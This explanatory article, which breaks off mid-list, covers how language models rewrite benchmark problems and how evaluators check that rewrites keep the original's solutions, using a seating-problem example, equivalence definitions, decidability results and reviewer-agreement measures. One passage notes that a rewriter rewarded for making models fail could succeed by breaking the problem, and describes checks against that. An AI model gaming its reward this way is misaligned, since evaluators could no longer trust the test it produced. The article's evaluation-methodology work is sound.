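# Checking that automatically rewritten problems keep the same solutions as their originals

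## Why problems are rewritten automatically, and how a rewrite goes wrong

A benchmark for language models is a collection of problems with known answers, and a model's score is the share it answers correctly. Many evaluators now have a program, usually another language model, reword each problem before the test. This takes far less work than writing new problems by hand, but the score is valid only if each reworded problem has the same solutions as the original. Most do, but some rewrites drop a condition or change which number has to be found, and these read as smoothly as correct ones.

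### Leaked tests and single wordings

People copy public test problems around the web, and the copies end up in the text that developers use to train models. Hou, Jiao and colleagues (2026) call this almost inevitable in *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration*, and they measured how much it can raise a score. Their starting model, a version of the older open model Llama-2-7B, solved about 22% of GSM8K, a test of 1,319 grade-school word problems. After further training on a mixture that included half of those problems, it solved about 54%. The starting model had already trained on as many ordinary GSM8K exercises as there were test problems in the mixture, so the gain comes mainly from having seen the test.

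Developers try to filter test problems out of their training data, but the filters are known to miss some. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes a search of all the training text for runs of eight tokens (words or pieces of words) that also occur in any of 208 benchmarks. Such a search cannot find a problem that someone has paraphrased or translated. For the models in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA's developers had a language model judge the likely matches. They found counterparts, some of them Chinese translations, for a quarter of the problems in MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, and removed these counterparts before training. In a trial on questions they had deliberately disguised, word overlap alone recovered 26% and the judge 87.5%. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports that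 paraphrased questions from GPQA, a graduate-level science test, went unnoticed in the training data for the model Soofi S until outsiders inspected the published dataset.

An outside evaluator usually cannot see a model's training data, but can test for memorization by rewriting problems. A model that has memorized a problem's text instead of learning the method should do worse when the story changes and the calculation stays the same. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Decontamination*, tested this by deliberately training Llama 2 on half of GSM8K's test problems, after which it solved 40.1% of that half. They then had GPT-4 change the setting of each suspect problem while keeping the numbers and the steps, and the figure fell to 30.9%. Llama 2 without the extra training went from 12.6% to 13.3% on the same rewrites.

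The other reason to rewrite problems is to test robustness. Users phrase the same question in many ways, and a benchmark with one wording per problem cannot show whether a model's answer depends on the phrasing. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases for each of about 53,000 multiple-choice questions and tested 34 models on them. Most models scored lower on the paraphrases than on the original wording, though their ranking hardly changed. The experiment needed about 265,000 rewrites, too many for people to write by hand or read in full.

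### From the original to the score

The usual pipeline starts from an original, meaning a source problem with its accepted answer. Here is one:

> Five people sit in a row. Ann and Ben may not sit together. How many seatings are possible?

Without the rule there are 5! = 120 seatings. To count the forbidden ones, we treat Ann and Ben as a single block. The block and the other three people can be arranged in 4! = 24 ways, and the pair can sit in two orders within the block, so there are 24 × 2 = 48 forbidden seatings. That leaves 120 − 48 = 72 allowed seatings.

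The original goes to the rewriter, the model or program that produces the new statement. The instructions can be very short. Hou and colleagues, who needed rewrites that imitated disguised leaks in training data, told their rewriter to rephrase the question significantly but keep all numbers and the final answer the same. A good rewrite of the seating problem might have five runners line up for a photograph, two of whom refuse to stand side by side. The answer is still 72. A rewrite that preserves what the evaluation needs preserved, as this one does, is called a faithful rewrite. An altered rewrite is one that should have been faithful but isn't.

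A checker then decides whether to keep the rewrite. Checkers differ widely in what they examine. Navarro Carranza (2025), in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, used a program that required the new text to be non-empty, to differ from the original and to be at least 60% as long. After three failed retries, the program kept the original wording. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, threw out near-copies, then asked GPT-4.1-mini, which had also written the rewrites, whether the two questions meant the same. A smaller model then tested whether each question implied the other.

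A rewritten problem that is kept needs an answer key, the reference answer a grader uses to mark responses. Evaluators keep the old key if the rewriter was supposed to change only the wording. If it also changed the numbers, they need a new key, which can be wrong even when the question is fine. *RePro* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) lets its rewriter change numbers and accepts a new key only if a machine-checked proof supports it.

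Finally, the model under test answers the rewritten problems, the grader compares its answers with the key, and the share of matches becomes the score. If the pipeline keeps the old key, no step after the checker compares the rewrite with its original, so any rewrite the checker wrongly accepts still counts toward the score.

### How the seating problem goes wrong

Suppose the rewriter turns the five people into five friends on a cinema bench and asks how many orders they can sit in, but leaves out the rule about Ann and Ben. The new problem is clear and solvable, and its answer is 120.

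A subtler failure is to keep the rule but change the number of solutions. Suppose the rewritten problem is about arranging five books on a shelf, where two of the books are identical and may not touch. It still has five items and a pair that must be kept apart. But swapping Ann and Ben gave a new seating because they were different people, whereas swapping identical books doesn't give a new arrangement, so the count halves from 72 to 36.

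In the third case, the rewriter writes that Ann may not sit at either end. She has three seats to choose from, and the other four people can fill the rest in 24 ways, which gives 3 × 24 = 72 seatings. The answer matches the original's, but the problem is different. Ann and Ben may now sit side by side in the second and third seats, and Ann may no longer sit at one end with Ben at the other. Each version allows 72 seatings, but they have only 36 in common. Both counts are (*n* − 2) × (*n* − 1)! for a row of *n* people, so a checker that compares only answers will pass this rewrite even if it tries other numbers of people.

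The common faults, again with the seating problem as the victim:

| Fault | What the rewrite does | Correct answer now |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped condition | Omits the rule about Ann and Ben | 120 |
| Added condition | Also puts Carl in the middle seat | 16 |
| Weakened condition | Forbids only Ann directly to the left of Ben | 96 |
| Changed quantity | Asks how many seatings break the rule | 48 |
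| Changed answer format | Asks for the count as a product of primes | 2³ × 3², which a simple grader will not match to "72" |
| Ambiguity | Seats the five "at a table", perhaps in a row, perhaps in a circle | 72 or 12 |
| Contradiction | Keeps the pair apart and also gives them the first two seats | no seating exists |
| Leaked answer | Mentions that 48 of the 120 seatings break the rule | 72, by one subtraction |

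Zhou and colleagues give a real example of a faulty rewrite, in which a week has eight days and the solver must work out the hours in it. A program can multiply 8 by 24 without failing, so checking that the solution code runs does not catch the error. The quantity asked for can also change when problems are turned into training data. Some of the disguised MATH-500 problems in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* asked for the sum of a fraction's numerator and denominator, where the originals had asked for the fraction.

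### What altered rewrites do to a score

Suppose 8% of the rewrites in a test no longer have the same answers as their originals but keep the old answer key, and the model being tested solves 95% of problems of this kind. It gets credit for 95% of the other rewrites but none of the 8%, because correct answers to the changed questions don't match the old key. Its score is about 87.4% (0.92 × 0.95), compared with 95% on the originals.

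The model in this example read every question as written and did as well on the altered ones as on the rest, but an evaluator who sees the 7.6-point gap will probably conclude, wrongly, that it is fragile under rewording or had memorized the originals. Worse, the old key favours reciting remembered answers, which the test should expose. When the cinema bench problem is given without its rule, a model that recognizes the problem and recites "72" gets the mark, while one that correctly works out 120 loses it.

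The calculation is close to a worst case because some altered rewrites, like the one about the end seats, have the same answer as the original. The 8% is an assumption, but a reasonable one, since Zhou and colleagues judged the answer key wrong in roughly 5 to 20% of the problems that three earlier rewriting methods produced.

Published gaps are about this size. Navarro Carranza measured drops of 6 to 10 points on school science questions and took them as a sign of memorization or brittleness, but also acknowledged that manual inspection found rewrites with added or missing information, without giving a count. One of the two models, Qwen2.5-7B, fell from 90% to 84% on the easier questions. If the model got every altered rewrite wrong, one altered rewrite in fifteen would be enough to produce that drop. The published checks cannot rule out that the drop was an artefact of altered rewrites,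 though this calculation doesn't show that it was.

Lunardi and colleagues defend their paraphrases indirectly. Models gave more distinct answers to the same question as paraphrases were added, and the curves looked similar when the paraphrases were added in reverse order. This argument is weak because a count of distinct answers cannot fall as wordings are added, and a paraphrase that changes the question is at least as likely to add new answers as a faithful one. The team left manual checks for later work.

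However, faulty rewrites are unlikely to explain the whole difference in scores. Faghih and colleagues found that models often fail on the original wording and succeed on a paraphrase, and marking an altered question against the old answer key should seldom turn a wrong answer into a right one. They also conclude that sensitivity to wording can be mistaken for a sign of leaked test data. So a gap between original and rewritten scores has at least three possible causes (memorization, sensitivity to wording and bad rewrites), and the scores alone don't distinguish them.

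Bad rewrites matter more for stronger models. Faghih and colleagues repeated their GSM8K analysis with a stricter checker, in which GPT-5 also had to approve each paraphrase. They measured the share of questions on which a model's result for the original wording differed from its majority result across the wordings. For GPT-4.1-mini, that share fell from 2.66% to 1.35%, so about half of its apparent instability disappeared with better checking. For Llama-3 8B, a much weaker model, it fell only from 13.68% to 13.10%. The stricter checker also left slightly fewer paraphrases per question, which may explain a little of the change. The paper's overall conclusions still hold under the stricter checker, as Faghih and colleagues stress.

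The arithmetic predicts this. A weak model makes so many mistakes of its own that a few bad rewrites barely change its score, while a model that never errs would score only 92% if 8% of the rewrites changed the solution. The same reasoning somewhat weakens the control in Zhu and colleagues' experiment. Their clean Llama 2 scored about the same on the rewrites as on the originals, but it solved only about one original problem in eight. If 8% of the rewrites had changed the solution, its score would have dropped by only one percentage point, too little to notice on some 660 questions.

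### False acceptance and false rejection

A checker can make two kinds of error. A false acceptance passes a rewrite that altered the problem, causing the kind of damage just calculated. A false rejection discards a faithful rewrite. The rewriter can then try again, but false rejections still cost money and can change the make-up of the test.

Suppose 80 of 1,000 rewrites are altered, and a checker catches three quarters of the altered ones but wrongly discards 5% of the faithful ones. It discards 106 rewrites, 46 of them faithful, and keeps 874 faithful rewrites and 20 altered ones. The model that is right 95% of the time now scores about 92.9%, so the checker has removed most of the false gap but left about two points.

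A stricter checker usually accepts fewer faulty rewrites but rejects more valid ones. One filter used by Zhou and colleagues asks a language model the same question three times and discards the candidate unless all three verdicts are favourable. They openly accept losing valid problems in order to reduce false acceptances. Their full pipeline, which ends in the machine-checked proof, kept 88% of GSM8K candidates and 59% of those from MATH, a larger set of competition problems. On MATH the share fell from 92% at the easiest level to 34% at the hardest. Some of the rejected problems were faulty, but others were sound and the software failed to find a proof. The team drew more candidates until each level had about 200 problems. This balances the levels, but within each level the remaining problems may still be skewed towards those that are easy to prove.

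## What it means for two problems to be equivalent

Whether a checker has wrongly accepted a rewrite depends on what the rewrite had to preserve. Some researchers who reformulate problems require exactly the same solutions, while others require only the same answer or the same method. The definitions below run roughly from strict to loose, though a few are neither stricter nor looser than others.

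Most of them start from a standard description of a problem. *LLM-Guided Evolutionary Search for Constraint Model Reformulation to Improve Solver Efficiency* (Michailidis, Tsouros and colleagues, 2026) also uses it. A constraint problem *P* has variables, a set of allowed values for each variable, and constraints on how the values may combine. A solution is an assignment of values that meets every constraint, and Sol(*P*) is the set of all solutions. In the seating problem, the variables are the five people and the values are the seats. The constraints are that no two people may share a seat and that Ann and Ben may not be neighbours. Sol(*P*) has 72 members.

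### From the same solutions to the same method

The strictest relation is Sol(*P*) = Sol(*Q*). Böhler, Hemaspaandra and colleagues define it for yes/no variables in *Equivalence and Isomorphism for Boolean Constraint Satisfaction*, where two sets of constraints are equivalent if every assignment satisfies both or neither. "Ann and Ben may not sit together" and "at least one person sits between Ann and Ben" are equivalent in this sense. The version with five runners is not equivalent to the original, because its solutions are orders of runners and Ann isn't a runner. Any change of story breaks this relation, so it is too strict for most rewritten benchmarks.

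We can loosen this definition by allowing a translation between solutions. *P* and *Q* are then equivalent if some function *f* pairs each solution of *P* with exactly one solution of *Q*, and a computer can work out both *f* and its inverse. For the runners, *f* replaces each person with a runner and each seat with a place in the line. Böhler and colleagues study a narrow form called isomorphism, in which the translation may only rename the variables.

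Whether two problems count as equivalent depends heavily on what the translation between their solutions is allowed to do. "Ann and Ben apart" and "Ann not at an end" both have (*n* − 2)(*n* − 1)! solutions for *n* people, but the order Ann, Carl, Ben, Dana, Eve satisfies only "Ann and Ben apart". There is still a fast two-way translation between the two solution sets. If Ann leaves the row and the others stay in order, she can go back into any of *n* gaps, counting the two outer ends. Keeping her away from Ben rules out the two gaps beside him, and keeping her off the ends rules out the two outermost gaps, so *n* − 2 gaps remain in both cases. The translation matches the remaining gaps under one rule with those under the other, in order from left to right, and moves Ann from her gap to its match.

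This translation works in both directions, and a computer could do it in moments for a thousand people. But it changes the order Ann, Carl, Ben, Dana, Eve to Carl, Ann, Ben, Dana, Eve, which puts Ann next to Ben. So a rewrite can be unfaithful even if its solutions match the original's one-to-one and the match is quick to compute.

Isomorphism correctly distinguishes the end-seat problem from the original. Both problems can be written with one yes/no variable for each combination of person and seat, 25 in all. In the end-seat problem, "Ann in seat 1" and "Ann in seat 5" are "no" in every solution. In the original, every variable is "yes" in at least one solution, so no renaming can turn one problem into the other.

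Optimization problems need a different relation, because people usually want only the best solution. *SOVER* (Bhattacharyya and Baranwal, 2026) compares the sets of minimizers. After translation, arg min *f* over the allowed solutions of *P* must equal arg min *g* over those of *Q*. In one of the paper's examples, a company needs at least 100 units of material. Supplier A charges $4 a unit and can deliver 60, and supplier B charges $6 and can deliver 70. The cheapest plan is 60 units from A and 40 from B, whether the costs are in dollars or in cents. The minimum cost changes from 480 to 48,000, however, so a checker that compares optimal values will wrongly reject the change from dollars to cents.

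Comparing best solutions can also be too lenient. In another example from Bhattacharyya and Baranwal, a workshop earns $50 on a desk and $30 on a bookshelf, has time for 100 items, and can sell at most 70 bookshelves. The best plan is 100 desks with or without the limit on bookshelves. They still class the version without the limit as a different problem, because their test requires the two problems to allow the same plans and rank them in the same order. This stricter test makes sense because a condition that doesn't affect the best plan now can affect it when the numbers change. If bookshelves earned $60, the best plan would be 70 bookshelves and 30 desks, for $5,700, while a rewrite without the limit would give 100 bookshelves and $6,000.

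In *FLARE*, Robbins, Lawless and colleagues (2026) require a translation in each direction that preserves the ranking of solutions, but the two translations need not undo each other. This allows reformulations that add helper variables. For example, one standard formulation of the travelling-salesman problem, which seeks the shortest tour through a set of cities, records only which roads the tour uses. Another adds helper variables for each city's position along the tour, and deleting these translates a solution back to the first formulation. Requiring a one-to-one match would rule out many useful reformulations of this kind, because several settings of the helper variables can correspond to a single solution.

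A reduction is looser still. It needs a function *r* that turns each instance *p* of one problem into an instance of the other, and a function *s* that turns solutions back, so that if *y* ∈ Sol(*r*(*p*)), then *s*(*y*) ∈ Sol(*p*). It also requires *r*(*p*) to have a solution whenever *p* does. A reduction goes in one direction only, and the new problem may lack many of the original's solutions.

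The definition has a loophole, because *s* could ignore *y* and solve *p* from scratch. Robbins and colleagues close it by requiring *s* to run in polynomial time, meaning within some fixed power of the size of the input, and by considering only NP-hard problems, which nobody knows how to solve that fast. But the time limit doesn't rule anything out for a problem as small as a school exercise, because *s* can discard any solution it receives and write down "Ann, Carl, Ben, Dana, Eve". Almost any solvable rewrite of "find an allowed seating" would then count as equivalent, so reductions are a poor standard for most benchmark problems.

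Michailidis and colleagues use a similar but more demanding test. They use a language model to rewrite constraint problems so that a solver can finish sooner. Comparing complete solution sets can take too much computation, so for each instance they take the one answer the new version produces, fix it in the original, and use the solver to check whether all the original constraints still hold. A seating rewrite that also puts Carl in the middle would pass, since every seating it allows is allowed in the original. That rewrite works for a host who needs one seating plan, but not for a test question about the number of seatings, because that number has fallen from 72 to 16.

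Evaluators who keep the old answer key often treat two problems *P* and *Q* as equivalent if they have the same final answer, ans(*P*) = ans(*Q*). For counting problems, this means |Sol(*P*)| = |Sol(*Q*)|. By this standard, the end-seat rewrite is equivalent to the original, but so is the question "What is 8 × 9?", because its answer is also 72.

The loosest relation keeps only the method. *P* and *Q* come from one template with different numbers *a* and *b*, and a single procedure *g* solves both, so ans(*P*) = *g*(*a*) and ans(*Q*) = *g*(*b*). Turning the five people into six is a rewrite of this kind. (Some rewriters keep even less, only the plan of a proof.) A new number can also make the method fail. *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* (Sayeedi, Sayeedi and colleagues, 2026) builds a benchmark around such cases. One is colouring the points of a network so that linked points have different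 colours. With two colours, a program can start anywhere, alternate colours along the links and look for a clash. With three colours, the template is the same but the problem is NP-complete, and nobody knows a fast method that always works.

The choice of relation decides which of these rewrites a checker should keep:

| Rewrite of the seating problem | Same solutions after renaming | One-to-one match by some fast translation | Each solution, after renaming, solves the original | Same count |
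|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five runners, two of whom must stand apart | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Ann not at an end | no | yes | no | yes |
| Ann and Ben apart, Carl in the middle | no | no | yes | no |
| No rule about Ann and Ben | no | no | no | no |

Only the renaming test separates the faithful rewrite from all three altered ones.

### One instance or all of them

Two problems can be equivalent at one size and not at others. If only three people sit in the row, keeping Ann and Ben apart means putting Carl in the middle, and keeping Ann off the ends means putting Ann in the middle. Swapping the names Ann and Carl makes the two problems identical. With four or more people, no renaming makes them identical. A checker that tried only three people would therefore accept the rewrite that keeps Ann off the ends.

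Robbins and colleagues found the same kind of mistake in earlier work. A system called EvoCut uses language models to propose extra constraints that should speed up a solver without removing any valid solution, and it tests them on examples. One of its constraints for the travelling-salesman problem forbids triangles through the first city. This removes no valid tours when there are four or more cities, because those tours never contain a triangle. With three cities, the tour is itself a triangle, so the constraint removes the only solution.

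A rewritten benchmark question with fixed numbers can keep the original answer key if the two versions are equivalent for those numbers. A rewritten template used to generate thousands of questions must be equivalent to the original for every set of numbers the generator might draw, which is much harder to establish.

### Four conditions for a legal rewrite

Two problems can have the same solution set and still differ in ways that matter for a test. Changing the question to how many seatings break the rule, or revealing that 48 do, leaves the set of allowed seatings unchanged.

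Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Task, Different Statement*, set out a broader standard in words. They call a rewrite legal if it meets four conditions:

- It keeps the meaning, which covers the entities, quantities, units, relations and assumptions that a reader needs to interpret the task.
- It keeps the constraints and the goal. The rewriter may not drop, weaken, add or replace any constraint that matters, or ask for something else.
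- It keeps the answer interface, meaning the set of correct final answers together with their type, precision and format.
- It leaks no answer. The rewriter works without seeing the answer key and may not insert intermediate results that a solver would have to work out.

The end-seat rewrite meets the condition on answers but not the one on constraints, so this standard rejects it even though the answer key is still correct. The standard also rejects "give the count as a product of primes", which changes the answer format but not the solution set.

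The conditions are fairly generous because they do not require the same route to the answer. One type of rewrite in the study, Decomposition, adds explicit subgoals without solving them. If a problem asks how many seatings keep Ann and Ben apart, a rewriter could apparently tell the solver to count all the seatings, count those in which Ann and Ben sit together, and subtract. These subgoals contain no intermediate result, but choosing that plan is the main difficulty of the problem. If a model needed the hint, its correct answer does not show that it can choose the plan itself.

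### Equivalence and difficulty

Zhang and colleagues measured how much accuracy changes when a problem is rewritten but the task stays the same. They took 1,064 problems in mathematics, logic and programming from eight benchmarks and gave the original and rewritten versions to eight models, with the same instruction to reason step by step. Besides Decomposition, they tried Typed Reformulation, which turns the task into another kind of reasoning (for instance, a calculation into a verification), and Concept Reduction, which removes incidental detail.

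On the original statements the models averaged 56.0%. When the researchers counted a problem as solved if the model got either the original or any of its legal rewrites right, the figure rose to 83.6%. That overstates what rewording does, because several attempts give a model several chances to be right. To estimate how much, they ran controls on GPT-4o mini, which solved 43.7% of the originals:

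| What GPT-4o mini received | Solved at least once |
|---|---|
| The original, six tries | 54.8% |
| The original and five free paraphrases | 60.3% |
| The original and the stored legal rewrites | 76.0% |

Repeated tries account for about a third of the gain in the last row. Most of the rest seems to come from how the statement presents the task.

The falls in accuracy are more telling because nobody can choose the best rewrite in advance. Typed Reformulation lowered accuracy by 24.6 points on problems that require a search and by 23.6 on classification problems, even though a model got credit if any rewrite of that type worked. In a further trial on 1,064 new problems, GPT-4o chose which ones to rewrite, and how, from the text alone. It rewrote about a fifth of them, and the models' accuracy on those fell by 5.6 points on average. A selection rule based on the earlier results raised accuracy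 by 11.0 points on the problems it rewrote, but by only about two points across the whole set.

These figures deserve some caution. In the trial where GPT-4o chose, Llama-3.1-8B lost 6.7 points overall but only one point on the one-fifth of problems that had changed, so its results on unchanged problems must have moved too. The worked examples also raise doubts about whether every rewrite was legal, despite a human audit. In one, the original asks how a typical person would judge the cause of a workplace event, while the rewrite asks for a policy-style evaluation and adds detail about the scenario. The model gets the rewrite wrong, but the rewrite looks like a different question. In another, the original tells a programmer to add a tuple to a list, and the rewrite asks what the list should look like afterwards. The model failed the original's test by changing the list in place, then passed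 on the rewrite by returning a new list, perhaps because the rewrite cleared up an ambiguity.

Sayeedi and colleagues found large effects with stricter checks. Their rewriter kept revising programming problems until a panel of models failed them, while a reference program and other models checked that each rewrite kept the original's answer and complexity class. Twelve models lost 29.6 points on the problems with fast solutions and 19.5 on the NP-complete ones. These effects are not typical of rewording, because the rewriter searched for wordings that cause failure. But reviewers found far too few unfaithful statements to explain the drops.

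Comparing a model's accuracy on two problems doesn't prove or refute that they are equivalent. For example, a model that can count seatings will probably score as well on the end-seat rewrite as on the original, even though the two aren't equivalent.

Psychologists separated equivalence from difficulty long before there were language models. Starting in 1974, Hayes and Simon published a series of papers, including one in 1976, on experiments with problem isomorphs, which are problems with different stories but exactly the same structure. They based these problems on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks of different sizes between pegs, one at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. In the "Monster Move" version, three monsters pass globes to one another, so the globes stand for the disks and the monsters for the pegs. In "Monster Change", each monster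 keeps its globe and changes the globe's size, so the monsters stand for the disks and the sizes for the pegs.

Each position and legal move in one version corresponds to one in the other. Yet *Processing Constraints and Problem Difficulty* (Kotovsky and Kushmerick, 1991) reports that people took about twice as long on Monster Change as on the other version. Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon extended the experiments in 1985 and found that the hardest version took up to 16 times as long as the easiest, which was the original puzzle with disks and pegs.

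The number of positions and the length of the shortest solution are the same in every version, so neither can explain the gap. Kotovsky and Kushmerick attribute it to working memory. A player checks a move in Monster Move by comparing the globes' existing sizes. In Monster Change, the player must first imagine a globe's new size, then remember it while making the comparison. People spent most of their time making slow moves that brought them no nearer to the goal. Once they had mastered the rules, they finished quickly, at much the same speed in every version.

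The explanation may not apply to language models, because a model can reread the whole statement as it works. The distinction still applies, since a faithful rewrite may be harder than its original.

### What a procedure can decide

No procedure can determine, for any two programs, whether they give the same output on every input. Such a procedure could be used to solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program eventually stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

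The argument uses two small programs, *A* and *B*. *A* returns 0 for every input. *B* takes a number *n*, runs *M* for *n* steps, and returns 1 if *M* has stopped by then and 0 otherwise. Both programs always finish. They agree on every input exactly when *M* never stops, so a method for deciding whether *A* and *B* are equivalent would also decide whether *M* halts.

The same example shows why agreement on tests is weak evidence of equivalence. If *M* stops at step 1,000,001, the two programs agree on every input up to a million and then differ. Testing can disprove equivalence by finding one input where the programs differ, but it can't prove equivalence for all inputs, however many tested inputs match.

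In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no procedure can tell, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. An equation with no such solution has the same solution set as 0 = 1, so no procedure can always decide whether two equations have the same whole-number solutions.

These results rule out a method that works for all pairs, but some particular pairs can still be proved equivalent. *Disproving Program Equivalence with LLMs* (2025) points out that the question is answerable for much real code. *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (2026) tests whether models can prove equivalence, using 100 pairs of equivalent programs in each of several languages. The model breaks the two programs into fragments and states how the fragments correspond, and a checker verifies each claim and how the claims fit together.

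Some restricted classes of problem have a complete procedure for checking equivalence. If every variable has finitely many values, a computer can try all the assignments and compare the solutions. For a problem about putting people in order, there are 120 assignments to try with five people, but about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ with twenty.

For yes/no variables, Böhler and colleagues use a better approach, based on the fact that two sets of constraints are equivalent exactly when each constraint in either set follows from the other set. The direction that fails also helps identify the fault. If a rewrite has dropped the rule about Ann and Ben, that rule no longer follows from the rewrite's constraints. If the rewrite has added a constraint on Carl's seat, that constraint doesn't follow from the original. The end-seat rewrite fails in both directions.

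Böhler and colleagues proved that how hard it is to decide whether two problems are equivalent depends on which constraints the problems may use. If the constraints all have one of four simple forms, such as conditions that each link at most two variables, a program can decide in polynomial time. Otherwise the task is coNP-complete: a counterexample is easy to check once found, but no known method is fast for every pair. In those cases, deciding whether two problems match after their variables are renamed is at least as hard.

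Problems with numbers are decidable if the arithmetic is simple enough. Solvers can handle linear constraints over whole and real numbers, and Bhattacharyya and Baranwal rely on this for part of their checks. Exact answers are not possible in general when a problem includes functions such as sines and exponentials, and their solver works to a numerical tolerance instead.

All these procedures take formulas or programs as input, but most test problems are written in ordinary language. If five people sit "at a table" in a rewritten problem, someone has to decide whether they sit in a row or a circle before any procedure can compare the problem with the original.

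## What human reviewers find, and how often rewrites change the problem

Most teams have people read the original and the rewrite and judge whether the task is still the same. These judgments are also the main evidence of how often rewriting produces faults. Published rates range from 1.5% to 47%, largely because the studies count different faults at different stages of filtering.

### How a review is run

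In the simplest design, reviewers see the original and the rewrite side by side and answer one yes-or-no question. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) used this design for factual claims rather than problems. Four language-processing researchers judged whether each rewritten claim kept the meaning of its source, with the changed words highlighted. They did not know which kind of rewriting had produced each claim, so they could not look harder for faults in the kinds they distrusted. They found the meaning unchanged in 81.8% of judgments.

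The errors that reviewers find depend on what they are asked to check. In *FormInv*, Thomas and Thomas (2026) had GPT-4o reword true theorems in eight ways, and people checked that the results read naturally. A closer review of 15 rewrites in which GPT-4o had changed a connecting phrase found seven of them wrong. One says that "a number divides the sum of two numbers exactly when it divides each". The theorem says only that a number which divides both also divides their sum. The converse is false, since 2 divides 1 + 1 but not 1. The faulty version reads naturally, so a reviewer asked only about fluency will pass it.

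Teams must also decide whether reviewers should solve the problem. Sayeedi and colleagues told their reviewers not to solve anything and to judge the rewrite only against the original. This is quicker, but it cannot reveal a wrong answer key. Zhou and colleagues also gave their auditors the key and asked whether it was correct, which usually means solving the problem. But a reviewer who checks only the key will pass the end-seat rewrite.

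Usually two or three people judge each item independently, and the team combines their votes. Suppose each of three reviewers notices an altered rewrite 80% of the time and wrongly flags 3% of faithful ones, and their mistakes are unrelated. A majority vote catches about 90% of the altered rewrites and discards only 0.3% of the faithful ones. If one flag is enough to discard a rewrite, the team catches over 99% of the altered rewrites but loses almost 9% of the faithful ones. Real reviewers tend to miss the same things, so adding reviewers helps less than these figures suggest.

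In *GSM-SEM* (Singh, Tu and colleagues, 2026), three annotators passed or failed each rewrite. If approval wasn't unanimous, the rewrite's solution was worked out again from scratch before the majority decided. Thomas and Thomas's two annotators settled their differences by discussion.

### Measuring agreement between reviewers

If reviewers often disagree about which rewrites are faulty, a fault rate based on their votes means little. Raw agreement is a poor guide, because two people who approve almost everything will agree on almost everything, even if neither reads with care. The usual remedy is Cohen's kappa, which compares the observed agreement *p*ₒ with the agreement *p*ₑ expected by chance:

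κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

If one reviewer flags a share *a* of the items and the other flags a share *b*, then *p*ₑ = *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). Kappa is 1 when the reviewers agree on everything and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a common rule of thumb that values above 0.6 are acceptable and values above 0.8 are strong. A related measure, Fleiss' kappa, handles more than two reviewers.

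Kappa can be low when faults are rare, even if reviewers agree on most rewrites. Suppose two reviewers read 100 rewrites and flag five each, but have only two of those in common. They agree on 94 rewrites and disagree on six. Chance agreement is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905, so kappa is only 0.37. If they had flagged 50 each and still disagreed on six, chance agreement would have been 0.5 and kappa 0.88.

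Kappa is uninformative when one reviewer passes every rewrite, because *p*ₑ then equals *p*ₒ and kappa is zero whichever rewrites the other reviewer fails. Singh and colleagues had two reviewers judge whether 70 trial rewrites were coherent. The reviewers agreed on 95.7% of them, but kappa was 0.000. The published figures fit one reviewer failing three rewrites and the other failing none.

The rarity of faults, which researchers tend to blame for a low kappa, is only part of the explanation, because kappa can be high for rare faults if reviewers flag the same items. In *From Geometric Labels to Semantic Understanding of Indoor Building Components* (2026), two groups checked 800 machine-written texts about parts of buildings, and each flagged about 6% for correction. Both groups flagged the same 41 texts and they disagreed on 11, giving a kappa of 0.87. In the example with 100 rewrites, the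 reviewers flagged eight between them but agreed on only two, so the low kappa reflects a real disagreement about what counts as a fault.

Some teams report another measure, AC1, which *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* recommends for skewed labels. It estimates chance agreement as 2*q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the average share of items flagged. For the 100 rewrites, AC1 is 0.93, which is high even though the reviewers seldom flagged the same rewrite. The four counts behind these measures are the most informative thing to publish: how many rewrites both reviewers passed, both flagged, only the first flagged, and only the second flagged.

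### Programming problems rewritten until models fail

Sayeedi and colleagues describe their review in unusual detail. Their study, from October 2026, covers 12 families of programming problems. Each family pairs an NP-complete problem with a close relative that has a fast solution. They wanted statements that hide which of the pair a solver is facing, and they divided the work of producing them among several models:

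| Role | Model | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Generator | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Writes every version of the statement |
| Panel | DeepSeek V4 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3 Coder, GLM-5 | Try to solve each version |
| Verifier | GPT-5.6 Luna | Scores each draft against the original |
| Expert | GPT-5.3-Codex | Criticizes rejected drafts and suggests changes |
| Held-out model | Kimi K3 | Takes only the finished test |

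The generator rewrites a textbook problem, for example by moving it to a new setting or stating the limits indirectly. The panel models then attempt the rewritten problem. If some succeed, an analysis of their reasoning identifies a shortcut they shared, and the generator tries to remove the wording that made it possible. This repeats until every panel model fails, up to a maximum of ten rounds.

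A generator rewarded for making models fail could succeed by breaking the problem, so each draft must pass several checks. A reference program must reproduce the examples in the new statement, text scans check for missing limits or leaked algorithm names, and a model outside the panel must solve the draft. The verifier then scores the draft from 0 to 5 on each of four qualities. The draft needs a 5 for faithfulness but only a 3 for natural style. No model may hold two roles, and the verifier comes from a different company than the generator.

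To see what slipped through, the team drew 20 finished statements at random from each half of each family, 480 in all. Three undergraduates read every one beside its original. All three were competitive programmers, with ratings of 1200 to 1399 on the contest site Codeforces, a fairly low band. They gave each statement one of three scores:

- 0 if it asked for anything different for some input, or was ambiguous, incomplete or wrong
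- 1 if it was faithful but stayed close to the original's wording
- 2 if it was faithful and substantially different

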